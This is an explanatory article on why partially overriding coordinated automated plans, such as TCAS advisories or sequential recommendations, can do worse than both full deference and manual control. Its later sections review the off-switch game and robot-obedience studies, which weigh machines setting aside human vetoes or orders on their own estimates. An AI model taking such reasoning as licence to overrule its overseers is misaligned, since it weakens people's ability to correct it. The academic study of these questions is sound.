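# When Selective Human Override of Coordinated Automated Decisions Makes Outcomes Worse

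## Coordinated decisions, overrides and the three outcomes to compare

Some automated systems issue several instructions at once that only work as a set. People can usually accept some and replace others, which is a safeguard in most settings. But following only some of the instructions can lead to a worse outcome than following all of them, and worse than what people would have arranged without the system. This can happen with only two instructions, as in collision avoidance between aircraft.

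Suppose two airliners, A and B, are flying toward each other at the same height. Each can stay level, or climb or descend by, say, 300 feet before they pass. A machine tells A to climb and B to descend. An air traffic controller working without the machine would send A down and keep B level. The table gives the vertical miss distance (the height difference between the aircraft when they are closest) for every pair of moves.

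| | B climbs | B stays level | B descends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A climbs | 0 feet, collision | 300 feet | 600 feet (the machine's plan) |
| A stays level | 300 feet | 0 feet, collision | 300 feet |
| A descends | 600 feet | 300 feet (the manual plan) | 0 feet, collision (the mixture) |

Either plan works if both crews follow it, and the machine's plan leaves more room between the aircraft. But if A's crew obey the controller while B's crew obey the machine, both aircraft descend and collide, even though each crew followed an instruction from a good plan. If instead A climbs as the machine instructs and B stays level as the controller instructs, 300 feet remain between them. Whether mixing the two plans causes harm therefore depends on which crew follows which plan.

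Airliners carry a real version of this machine, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which meets an international standard called ACAS. When TCAS detects a likely collision, it gives the crew a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, the unit that first identifies the threat selects a direction from the geometry of the encounter and sends the other aircraft a restriction such as "do not pass above". The second unit then selects the opposite direction. If both units select the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its advisory. EUROCONTROL acknowledges in a footnote that "coordination" may be a misleading word for this,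 since each unit only transmits its intended direction. Neither unit takes the pilots' intentions into account.

That is why a half-followed plan can be worse than no equipment. Suppose A carried no TCAS and began to descend. B's unit would track the descent and could tell B's crew to climb. With TCAS aboard, A's unit has already announced a climb, which steers B's unit toward a descent even if A's pilot then descends. *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, from Britain's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), says flight crews must learn that failing to respond makes the other aircraft's system less effective than if their own aircraft had carried none. ICAO (2022), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, cites guidance that manoeuvres opposite to an RA may reduce vertical separation, particularly when the two systems have coordinated. EUROCONTROL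 warns that inappropriate responses create risks that can exceed those of unequipped aircraft.

These warnings to crews don't measure the risk, so estimating its size requires other sources. The table also makes a wrong response look more final than it is, because a real unit reassesses the encounter every second and can change its advisory.

### The terms and the test

A *coordinated decision* is a set of actions that a system or a person chooses together, where the value of each action depends on the others happening too. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) expressed this dependence as coordination constraints between the roles in a team, which may have to run at the same time, in a fixed order, or within a combined cost. Their software rescheduled meetings and handled other daily business for a research group. A typical constraint was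 that everyone should arrive at a meeting together. For the two aircraft, the constraint is that they must not make the same move.

*Full deference* means that people carry out every part of the automated decision as issued, so A climbs and B descends. *Full manual control* means that the automated system is absent and people decide every part. A controller who ignores TCAS while its advisories still reach the cockpits does not have full manual control, because pilots may still carry out part of the automated decision.

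*Selective override* is everything in between: a person carries out some parts of a coordinated decision and replaces or blocks others. Blocking matters as much as replacing. Scerri and colleagues considered software agents that hand a decision to a human user and wait for the answer. If the user is out of contact, the agent can fail to do its part in a joint activity and the delay harms the rest of the team, even though the user has made no decision, let alone a mistaken one.

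The test for harm throughout is whether the mixed outcome is *worse than both*, meaning below full deference and also below full manual control. In symbols, with *D* for the value of full deference, *C* for full manual control and *M* for the mixture, the condition is

*M* < min(*D*, *C*).

In the two-aircraft example, the mixture of automated and manual decisions meets the test of being worse than both alternatives. The aircraft miss each other by 0 feet, compared with 600 feet under full deference and 300 feet under the manual plan. If B's crew had stayed level and A's crew had climbed, the miss distance would have been 300 feet. That mixture fails the test because it is worse than full deference but only equal to the manual plan.

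### Why the usual finding is weaker

A large experimental literature already reports that people working with AI do worse than they should, but most of it uses a much easier standard. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of scores so that results from different tasks can share a scale). The better of the two was sometimes the human, so this figure does not by itself show that human involvement does damage, although people often cite it as evidence of that.

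The same review calls the stricter condition, in which the combination outperforms neither the human nor the AI, "negative synergy". On average, combinations outperformed the *worse* of the two by 1.14 standard deviations, so the typical result falls between the two baselines. When the AI was better than the human, combinations did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations but better than the human alone by 0.74. Results varied widely between experiments, so some may well have fallen below both baselines, but this is not typical.

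One of the experiments in the review, by Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, illustrates the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The combination did four percentage points worse than the AI alone, which is the usual finding, but it would have had to fall below 55% to be worse than both. In classifying photographs of birds, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, better than either alone.

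Most studies cannot apply the stricter test because they leave out one of the three arms (the conditions a study compares). *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and update results on generative AI, and by October 26, 2026 it had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 54 of the 451 experiments had also measured the AI alone, and in those the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of human alone and AI alone. The other experiments can show whether the AI helped, but not what full deference to it would have achieved.

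There are good reasons for this gap. As Vaccaro and colleagues noted in the 2024 review, the useful comparison is with the unaided human where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. In aviation, the unaided human is usually the missing comparison, because airliners have to carry TCAS and current records don't include a matching set of flights without it. Each real encounter also happens only once, so if a pilot departs from an advisory, the result of obeying it has to be reconstructed.

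It is nevertheless possible to measure all three outcomes in one study, and the mixture does not always do worse. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) reports a study in which 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. It compares unaided players, the AI agent on its own, and players who picked from a short list of actions selected by the AI. The players with the short list beat unaided players by about 30% and the AI by a little over 2%. However, they chose within limits set by the AI, which is milder than overruling it.

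### Single recommendations are a different case

Most of the experiments behind these averages do not resemble the case of the two aircraft. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and the typical task was to choose from a fixed set of options about one item, such as a review or an image. Suppose software labels a hundred unrelated photographs and a person wrongly changes ten of the labels. The other ninety are as accurate as they were, because an override in this kind of task affects only the item being overridden.

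If the person chooses between the machine's label and their own, the outcome for any one photograph cannot be worse than both labels. The average over many photographs can be worse than both baselines, the machine alone and the person alone, but only if the person tends to override the machine where it was right and defer where it was wrong. Someone who overrode at random would, on average, perform between the two baselines.

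Coordinated decisions lack that floor. If the crews of A and B each tossed a coin to choose between the machine's instruction and the controller's, one encounter in four would end in a collision, even though neither plan produces one when both crews follow it. The collisions come from mixing the two plans, not from anyone's bad judgement about when to trust the machine.

Worse performance by a human and an AI together than by the better of the two alone is therefore poor evidence of a coordination problem, since it can happen where there is nothing to coordinate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a mathematical model of one person with one AI adviser. The person shows correlation neglect, meaning they treat the AI's advice as fresh evidence even where it rests on information they already had. Past a certain level of AI ability, the AI alone outperforms the person,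 with or without its advice. If their information overlaps heavily, this happens as soon as the AI becomes more capable than the person. A person who weighed the advice correctly would always add something. The loss in the model comes entirely from weighing the advice incorrectly, since there is no joint plan to break.

The cases differ in whether the value of one action depends on another, not in the number of advisers. A single adviser's series of recommendations may be one coordinated decision spread over time, because an early step can be wise only if a certain later step follows. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) described such situations with an adherence level, the share of recommendations a person follows, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They found that partial adherence can do strictly worse or strictly better than either the person's own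 policy or the recommended policy alone.

### One person overriding, or several

"Selective override" suggests someone who reviews a plan and rejects the parts they dislike, which is sometimes accurate. For example, a supervisor who approves the routes for a fleet of drones and changes two of them can see the other routes on the same screen. They may lack the time or skill to work out how the changes affect the other routes, but the information is available, and a timely warning could draw their attention to it.

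In the two-aircraft case, each crew controls only one aircraft and receives only its half of the machine's plan. EUROCONTROL notes that crews cannot tell from the traffic display what other crews intend to do or what instructions controllers have given them. Controllers cannot be expected to know of a resolution advisory (RA) until a pilot reports it, and before then a controller may in good faith give an instruction in the opposite direction. To the pilot of aircraft A, this looks like a choice between two complete authorities, the machine and the controller, but the pilot cannot see whose instruction B is following, which is the most important fact.

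So nobody chose the mixture, and telling each person to use better judgement would not have prevented it. For the same reason, results from one setting may not apply to the other. An experiment in which one supervisor sees the whole plan may be a poor guide to how crews act when each sees only its own part, and accidents among people who could not see each other's actions are not evidence that a well-informed supervisor would have done the same.

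Few kinds of evidence on selective override supply all three outcomes. Simulations can replay one encounter under full deference, full manual control and a mixture of the two, but they rest on assumptions about how people respond. Laboratory experiments observe real people, but on simpler tasks, and they often omit one of the three conditions. Field records show how often people depart from automated advice but seldom what would have happened otherwise. Accident investigations, such as the one into the 2002 collision at Überlingen, can trace the mechanism closely in a single case but do not show how common it is.

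## Theory: why a mixture of two plans can be worse than either

A mixture of two plans is worse than both when the parts of each plan depend strongly enough on one another. With only two actions, one can calculate exactly how strong that dependence must be.

### The interaction term

Suppose a machine and a person each have a plan for the same two actions. *Vm* is the value of the machine's whole plan, which people get through full deference. *Vh* is the value of the person's whole plan, which they get through full manual control. There are two mixtures. One combines the machine's first action with the person's second and is worth *X*. The other combines the person's first action with the machine's second and is worth *Y*. The *interaction term* is the amount by which the two whole plans together outscore the two mixtures:

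*I* = *Vm* + *Vh* − *X* − *Y*.

If each action adds a fixed amount regardless of the other action, *I* is zero, because the two mixtures contain the same four actions as the two plans. A positive *I* means that actions are worth more when combined with the other action from the same plan.

The average mixture is worth (*X* + *Y*)/2, which by the definition of *I* equals

(*Vm* + *Vh*)/2 − *I*/2.

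The worse of the two plans lies half the gap below their midpoint, so it is worth

(*Vm* + *Vh*)/2 − |*Vm* − *Vh*|/2.

The midpoint is the same in both lines. The average mixture is therefore worse than both plans exactly when

*I* > |*Vm* − *Vh*|.

Suppose a machine plan is worth 10, a human plan is worth 6 and each of the two mixtures is worth 2. Then *I* = 10 + 6 − 2 − 2 = 12, and the gap between the plans is 4. Someone who carries out half of each plan gets 2, but would have got 6 without the machine. If the mixtures were worth 6 each, *I* would be 4, equal to the gap, and mixing would do as well as manual control. If they were worth 8 each, *I* would be zero, and the value of mixing would be halfway between the values of the two plans.

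The test is easiest to meet when the two plans are about equally good, because even a small positive interaction then exceeds the gap between them. That is also when a supervisor has the least reason to stick to one plan throughout. If the machine's plan were worth 10 and the person's 0, *I* would have to exceed 10, which means the mixtures would have to do harm.

The condition concerns the average of the two mixtures. For the two aircraft described earlier, *I* is 600 + 300 − 0 − 300 = 600 feet, which exceeds the gap of 300 feet. The mixtures therefore average 150 feet, which is worse than either plan, although one of them only ties with the manual plan. When the condition is met, at least one mixture must be worse than both plans, but the other may be harmless.

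A mixture can also be worth less than both plans without any interaction. Suppose the machine's two actions contribute 2 and 8, and the person's contribute 5 and 1, so the plans are again worth 10 and 6. A person who keeps the machine's first action and replaces its second ends up with the worse action in both positions and gets 2 + 1 = 3. The other mixture is worth 5 + 8 = 13, so the two mixtures together are worth 16, the same as the two plans, and *I* is zero. A mixture cannot fall below both plans without interaction if the machine's plan is the best of the four combinations. Neither mixture can then be worth more than *Vm*, so if one is worth less than *Vh*, the two together are worth less than *Vm* + *Vh*, and *I* must be positive.

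### When nobody chooses the mixture

Often no one decides which mixture will occur. Suppose each action follows the machine with probability θ, the adherence level, and the person's plan otherwise, and that the two choices are independent. People then carry out the machine's whole plan with probability θ², the human plan with probability (1 − θ)², and each mixture with probability θ(1 − θ). The expected value simplifies to

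θ*Vm* + (1 − θ)*Vh* − θ(1 − θ)*I*.

The first two terms are what people would get on average by picking one whole plan at random and sticking to it. The last term is the cost of mixing. When the machine's plan is the better one and *I* exceeds the gap, the expected value is below manual control for every adherence level between zero and

1 − (*Vm* − *Vh*)/*I*.

With the numbers above, this threshold is 1 − 4/12, or two thirds. A team that follows each of the machine's instructions 60% of the time gets 5.52 on average and would do better to switch the machine off.

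These results depend on how one scores the outcomes. The crews who toss coins pass 300 feet apart on average, the same as under the manual plan, despite their collisions. If a safe pass instead scores 1 and a collision scores 0, both plans are worth 1, the mixtures are worth 0 and 1, the interaction term is 1 and the gap is zero. Any independent mixing is then worse than both plans. The second scale is the sensible one for a safety system, because extra separation in one encounter doesn't make up for a collision in another.

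Larger plans can be mixed in more ways. Twenty actions with two options each allow more than a million mixtures. If people follow each instruction 90% of the time, independently, they carry out a ten-part plan in full only 35% of the time. Whether that matters depends on which parts rely on each other, and in many real plans most parts will not rely on the others.

### The theory of the second best

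Economists have long known that changing one part of a good plan and leaving the rest as it was can be a mistake. According to Suranovic's *The Theory of the Second-Best*, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster formalised the point in 1956. The encyclopedia entry *Theory of Second Best* traces the idea further back, to Vilfredo Pareto's work at the start of the twentieth century and to a 1947 book by Paul Samuelson.

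An economic optimum usually requires several conditions to hold at once, for example that in every market the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if one condition cannot hold, the best available option generally violates the others too.

Suppose one pump fills a tank and another drains it, and control software sets both to 10 litres a second. Each pump runs best at 10, and the two rates should also match. The penalty is the sum of each rate's squared distance from 10, plus the squared difference between the two rates. The software's plan has a penalty of zero. An operator then turns the filling pump down to 4 and leaves the other at 10.

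| Filling pump | Draining pump | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 (the software's plan) | 0 |
| 4 | 10 (the mixture) | 36 + 0 + 36 = 72 |
| 4 | 7 (the best response) | 36 + 9 + 9 = 54 |
| 4 | 4 (the operator's plan) | 36 + 36 + 0 = 72 |

The best setting for the draining pump is now 7, which no one had planned. The software's instruction of 10 was right only while the first pump also ran at 10. If the pumps served separate tanks, there would be no penalty for mismatched settings, and 10 would still be right. The encyclopedia entry makes the same qualification for economies, where the answer depends on the whole underlying structure and on how the distortion relates to the rest of it.

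The table also shows that the second-best result does not imply that a mixture is worse than both plans. The mixture costs 72, the same as the operator's own plan of running both pumps at 4. If the penalty for a mismatch doubles, the mixture costs 108 while the operator's plan still costs 72, so the mixture is worse than both. Almost any dependence between the parts makes the remaining instructions out of date, but it must be stronger to leave people worse off than they were without the machine.

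A second departure from the plan can sometimes repair the first. Once aircraft A descends, the machine's instruction to B is the worst of B's three possible moves. Climbing would restore the full 600 feet, but neither the machine nor the controller instructed B to climb. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* describes the economic counterpart. If a system violates two or more of the conditions for an optimum, removing one violation may not help, and adding another may. A rule of following the machine wherever possible is therefore unsafe once someone else has stopped following it.

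*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the mathematical model behind the theorem from its economic interpretation and argues that it extends to many other domains, which would support applying it to cockpits and pumps as well as markets. According to the review *Second‐Best Theory*, early economic work examined whether a policymaker should keep applying the ideal rules in the sectors it controls when other sectors are distorted. Software that controls only part of a plan, when a human has overridden the rest, faces much the same question.

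A more serious objection is that the theory gives little practical guidance. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* compares it to "filling imaginary economic boxes", adapting J. H. Clapham's 1922 complaint about other economic categories. The complaint also applies to overrides. The theorem implies that the remaining instructions may need to change, but working out how requires knowing the values of the mixtures, which few organisations have measured.

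### Why no single change improves a joint optimum

Team theory describes the same problem from the point of view of the people involved. It goes back to work by the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, including *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (1958). A team is a group whose members share one goal, expressed as a common utility function, but each have only partial information and partial control. Varaiya (1972) surveyed the mathematics of such groups in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*. Each member needs a rule that states what to do given what they see. The task is to choose these rules together, in advance, so that the expected result is as good as possible.

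At such an optimum, no member can improve the expected result by changing only their own rule. If a member could, the changed set of rules would be better than the original, so the original would not have been the optimum. Therefore, a person who replaces one instruction in an optimal plan, using the same information and pursuing the same goal, cannot raise the expected result and may lower it, however skilled they are.

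The argument allows for justified overrides. A controller may know about an aircraft that the machine cannot detect, in which case the machine has solved the wrong problem. The person may also have goals that the machine's designers left out, such as a passenger's comfort. And the plan may not be optimal, since real software often computes only an approximation. But good private information does not make it safe to change one part of the plan alone. If crew A has a sound reason to descend but crew B doesn't know about it, B's instruction is still based on A climbing.

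A plan that no single change can improve may still be far from the best, so the converse of the result is false. In the example with values 10, 6 and 2, changing one action lowers the value of the human plan from 6 to 2 and that of the machine's plan from 10 to 2. If an organisation using the human plan tried out the machine's plan one action at a time, the first change would lower the value from 6 to 2. A reasonable manager would then cancel the project, even though the full machine plan is worth 10. A gradual rollout, normally the cautious choice, can therefore be a poor test of a coordinated system.

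### Decisions taken one after another

The parts of a plan can also follow each other in time, as when one person makes a series of decisions in medicine or maintenance. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model this as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated decisions. At each step, the world is in one of several states. The person chooses an action and collects a reward, and the world moves to its next state. A discount factor λ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If λ is 0.5, a reward one step away counts for half its value and a reward two steps away for a quarter.

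A policy gives an action for every state. The person has a baseline policy, which is what they would do unaided, and the algorithm recommends another. What happens in practice is a blend:

effective policy = θ × algorithm + (1 − θ) × baseline.

At each step, the person follows the algorithm with probability θ and their own habit otherwise. The model does not specify why people depart from the advice. They might distrust the software or have information it lacks.

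The harmful example has five states. The person starts in state 1, which gives no reward, and can go to state 2, which gives a reward of 0.1, or state 3, which gives none. From either one, the person can go to state 4, which gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, or state 5, which gives none forever. The baseline policy goes from 1 to 3 to 4. It never visits state 2, but from there it would go to state 5. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet compare state 2 to a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing. The algorithm goes from 1 to 2 to 4 and so collects the extra 0.1.

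With a discount factor of 0.5, reaching state 4 on the second step is worth 0.50 and passing through state 2 is worth 0.05. There are four possible routes.

| First step follows | Second step follows | Route | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 1, 2, 4 | 0.55 |
| Baseline | Baseline | 1, 3, 4 | 0.50 |
| Algorithm | Baseline | 1, 2, 5 | 0.05 |
| Baseline | Algorithm | 1, 3, 5 | 0 |

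The interaction term is 0.55 + 0.50 − 0.05 − 0 = 1.0, twenty times the gap between the two policies. The formula for independent mixing carries over unchanged, because two steps in time work like two parts of a plan. The expected return is

0.50 − 0.95θ + θ².

A person who follows 90% of the recommendations takes the algorithm's full route 81% of the time and the baseline's full route 1% of the time. The other 18% of the time, they end up in state 5. Their average return is about 0.455, which is worse than the 0.50 they would get by ignoring the algorithm altogether. The return is lowest at 47.5% adherence, at about 0.274. Any adherence level between 0 and 95% gives a lower return than ignoring the algorithm.

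The mixture does worse mainly because the algorithm leads people into a state they handle badly. The baseline's poor choice in state 2 does no harm as long as nobody goes there. The algorithm sends people to state 2 on the assumption that they will also follow its next instruction, but some of them make the baseline's choice instead.

But this accounts for only part of the loss, because the algorithm's policy has a similar flaw. It sends anyone in state 3 to state 5, which does no harm under full adherence because nobody then reaches state 3. Changing that instruction to send them to state 4 instead raises the return at 47.5% adherence from 0.274 to about 0.399. The corrected advice is still worse than manual control at any adherence level below 90%. Sensible instructions for states that nobody reaches under full adherence would therefore remove some of the harm, but the rest comes from how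 people behave in state 2.

The result also depends on people switching between the policies partway through. Suppose a doctor follows the algorithm throughout treatment for 90% of patients and the baseline throughout for the other 10%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that the expected return is then the weighted average of the two policies' returns. In the example that is 0.545, compared with 0.455 for a doctor who decides afresh at each step whether to follow the algorithm. Both doctors follow 90% of the advice, so the adherence rate alone is a poor measure of the risk.

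### How large the loss can be

Proposition 4.1 in the paper generalizes the claim. For any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1 and any amount *M*, there is a decision problem in which following the algorithm's advice at that level returns at least *M* less than manual control, even though the advice is optimal for someone who follows all of it.

The proof uses the same five states and lets the discount factor approach 1, so that the rewards in state 4 add up over a longer future. With a discount factor of 0.9, manual control returns 8.10 and 90% adherence returns 6.72. At 0.99, they return 98.01 and 80.46. The absolute loss becomes "arbitrarily large" because the returns also grow without limit. As a share of the manual return, the loss rises from 9% at a discount factor of 0.5 to about 18% at 0.99, and in this family of examples it can never exceed half, whatever the adherence level.

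For each adherence level, the proposition's proof constructs a case in which the damage is large, but a given hospital or factory may not face such a case. The person must switch between policies from step to step, the baseline must include a bad choice in a state that the algorithm leads into, and the algorithm must not account for partial adherence. The baseline also stays fixed, so the person never learns to handle state 2 better. That assumption is the least realistic of these for a routine task, although it may be reasonable for rare emergencies, where people get little practice.

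Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the best advice is the same at every adherence level when one decision has no effect on the next, as with patients who arrive independently for treatment.

Losses were smaller in less contrived problems. In a standard model of machine maintenance with a discount factor of 0.99, the baseline was to always wait and never repair. Ignoring partial adherence reduced the return by up to 13.34% compared with the best available advice, but there was no loss when people followed at least 88% of the advice. With a more sensible baseline, the largest loss was 4.01%. In a simplified model of drug dosing, the largest loss was 6.52% when the baseline was always a low dose, 0.97% when it was a medium dose and close to zero when it was a high dose. The losses therefore depended heavily on what people did when they weren't following the machine. These percentages measure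 the shortfall against better advice at the same adherence level, so they don't by themselves show that anyone did worse than under manual control.

### Recomputing the advice

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose changing the advice rather than people's behaviour. The algorithm should look for the recommendation that works best given that people will follow it only some of the time. This is no harder than the original problem. One replaces each action's consequences with a blend in which the recommended action happens with probability θ and the baseline action with probability 1 − θ. Solving the blended problem by the usual methods gives the best advice for adherence level θ.

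In the five-state example, one can do this by hand, working backwards. State 4 is worth 2 because it pays 1 now, a half at the next step, and so on. State 3 is worth 1, since both the baseline and the best advice lead from there to state 4. State 2 is worth 0.1 + θ, because the person collects 0.1 and then reaches state 4 only if they follow the next instruction. Sending people to state 2 is therefore worthwhile only when 0.1 + θ exceeds 1, which requires adherence above 90%. Below that level, the algorithm should recommend the route people already take, which keeps the return at 0.50 instead of letting it fall.

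The recomputed advice can never do worse than the baseline, because recommending the baseline is always an option. Higher adherence also never lowers the return if the advice is updated to match, but it can if the advice stays fixed. In the example, a training programme that raised adherence from 10% to 45% without changing the advice would make results worse. The best advice changes in jumps as adherence rises, and above some level it is the same as the advice for perfect followers, so small lapses may need no adjustment.

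An organisation seldom knows the exact adherence level. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if adherence lies within a known range, the advice computed for the lowest value in that range has the best worst case. A lower bound is easier to estimate than an exact figure, but advice based on it can be overcautious. If adherence in the example lies between 85% and 99%, following this rule means recommending the baseline route, which gives up a possible gain of about 0.045 to avoid a possible loss of about 0.021.

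The harder requirement is to know the baseline. The damage arises in states that people do not normally enter, so past records may contain few or no examples of what they do there. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend the method to an uncertain baseline by planning for the worst one in a plausible set, but someone still has to specify that set. They also point out that when the algorithm and the baseline recommend the same action, one cannot tell from the records whether the person was following the advice. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) instead presents an algorithm that learns adherence-aware advice by trial and error in an unknown environment, which is an uncomfortable method when the errors are the accidents one wants to prevent.

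Checking existing advice can be harder than computing new advice. Suppose a person adopts the algorithm's recommendation in at most a given number of states. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that even closely approximating the worst possible result is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard). A safety reviewer therefore cannot expect to find the most dangerous selection of overrides in a large plan by exhaustive search.

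Grand-Clément and Pauphilet published the peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Management Science* in January 2026, with the same guarantee of improving on the baseline. The editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes the resulting policies as letting people deviate "without a severe loss in performance".

The model has one decision-maker, but the idea behind the remedy also works for the two aircraft. TCAS could have instructed A to descend and B to climb, which also leaves 600 feet between them. Since the controller wanted A to descend too, the two mixtures would have left 300 and 600 feet, the interaction term would have been zero, and no combination of crews following or ignoring TCAS could have caused a collision. The two TCAS plans are equally good if both crews follow them, but only one is safe to mix with the controller's. To select that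 one, TCAS would need the controller's instruction before it was given, and it has no access to that information.

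## Theory: when overriding part of a plan is right

Changing the reward in state 5 of the five-state example makes partial adherence beneficial instead of harmful. The reward is zero in the harmful version, but Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also work through a version in which it is 2 at every step, twice the reward in state 4. The person's habit still leads from 1 to 3 to 4 and the algorithm still recommends 1 to 2 to 4, so neither plan reaches state 5, which is now the best destination. With a discount factor of 0.5, the four routes have these returns.

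| First step follows | Second step follows | Route | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 1, 2, 4 | 0.55 |
| Baseline | Baseline | 1, 3, 4 | 0.50 |
| Algorithm | Baseline | 1, 2, 5 | 1.05 |
| Baseline | Algorithm | 1, 3, 5 | 1.00 |

The interaction term is −1.0, and each mixture beats both plans. Someone who follows the algorithm with probability θ at each step gets 0.50 + 1.05θ − θ² on average. This average is higher than either plan's result when θ is between 5% and 100%, and it peaks at about 0.78 when θ is 52.5%.

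A person who knew which instruction to reject would do even better. Following the algorithm in state 1 and overriding it in state 2 always returns 1.05, but random mixing produces that combination at most a quarter of the time.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet remark that partial adherence cannot beat both policies in their model if either one is optimal. By definition, no mixture can outperform an optimal policy. They add that partial adherence could beat both policies for other reasons in richer models, where the person and the algorithm each have only part of the information or have different goals. Their review of field research includes an example from the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where software recommends a box size for each order. The software does not account for items that fold or compress, so workers can sometimes use a smaller box.

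### What a veto is worth

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues modelled the value of letting a person stop a machine. A robot considers an action worth *U* to a human, where *U* may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or block it. Doing nothing is worth 0. The robot aims to benefit the human but is uncertain about *U*.

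*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A software assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, and as far as it can tell, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, the user approves the booking when its value is positive and otherwise refuses and gets 0. The value is positive 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking, because the veto removes the bad bookings.

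Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always judges correctly, a machine that waits for approval never does worse than one that acts without it, and does strictly better if the action could either help or harm the human. They don't extend this result to people who judge poorly. They say, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

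For a robot whose estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they give the net gain from waiting as

σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*.

Here *s* is the average rate at which the human's probability of approving an action increases with the action's true value, and *c* is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The veto is most valuable when the robot is very uncertain and the human's answers reflect what is good for them. Frequently overruling actions that the robot has strong reason to favour reduces its value.

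How often a user can err before a veto does more harm than good depends on how much the assistant already knows. Suppose the hotel user gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. Asking is then worth 18 − 26*e*, which beats booking outright unless the user errs more than about 31% of the time. Now suppose the assistant has better information and the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Booking outright is worth 40, and asking a perfect judge is worth only 40.5. Neth calculates that an error rate above about 1.2% makes asking the worse choice. If the user errs 10% of the time, asking is therefore better for the first assistant, but booking outright is better for the second. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that waiting for approval is never the best option for a machine with no uncertainty when the person sometimes errs.

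These calculations assume that the machine's uncertainty is realistic. If the assistant puts the range at −10 to 90 when it is really −40 to 60, it will do without a veto that was worth having. Neth objects that designers wanted machines to defer because it is hard to specify what people want, and that specifying the right uncertainty about what people want is presumably just as hard. He also distinguishes considering an objection from having to obey it. A machine that makes the final choice itself can't expect to lose by considering an objection, provided it updates its estimates properly, but a machine that must obey can lose.

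### When obedience costs more than it gains

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two kinds of robot that receive a series of orders from a human who knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The first obeys every order. The second uses the orders to estimate what the human wants, then acts on that estimate. With a correct model of the human, the best robot of the second kind never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it obeys every order only if the human never errs. The obedient robot therefore does worse on average whenever the human is fallible. The difference is eventually larger when the human errs more often, although the second robot also takes longer to learn from such a person's orders.

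The result reverses if the robot's model omits something the human cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten relevant features, a robot that was missing features could do worse than a fully obedient one. A robot that considered extra, irrelevant features still came out ahead, and it obeyed more often. Milli and colleagues therefore proposed a test in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how many look sensible, judging each by an estimate of the human's preferences fitted to that order alone. Nearly all of them should. If they don't, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but err on the side of obedience until then.

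This is a strong argument for human override, because designers rarely know that their model is complete. But in the simplified setting that Milli and colleagues analyse, each decision is independent of the next. The off-switch game has only one decision, though *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends it to many steps. None of these analyses establishes the value of a veto when other actions go ahead assuming the vetoed one will happen.

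### Vetoing one part of a joint plan

Suppose the travel assistant has also bought a flight for that evening, and arriving with nowhere to stay is worth −30. The user sees only the hotel booking and, as before, refuses it whenever its value is below zero. The average result is 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 30 = 6, compared with 10 for booking without asking. The user still knows their own tastes perfectly, but their veto now lowers the average by 4 instead of raising it by 8. If they would have arranged a trip worth 8 by themselves, the partly vetoed plan is worse than both that trip and the assistant's full plan.

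The veto fails here because the user treats refusing the hotel as worth zero, when it actually leaves them with a flight and no hotel. A user who knew about the flight would refuse only hotels worth less than −30, which happens 10% of the time and gives an average result of 10.5. So an informed veto helps only slightly, and the right rule is to accept most of the hotels the user dislikes.

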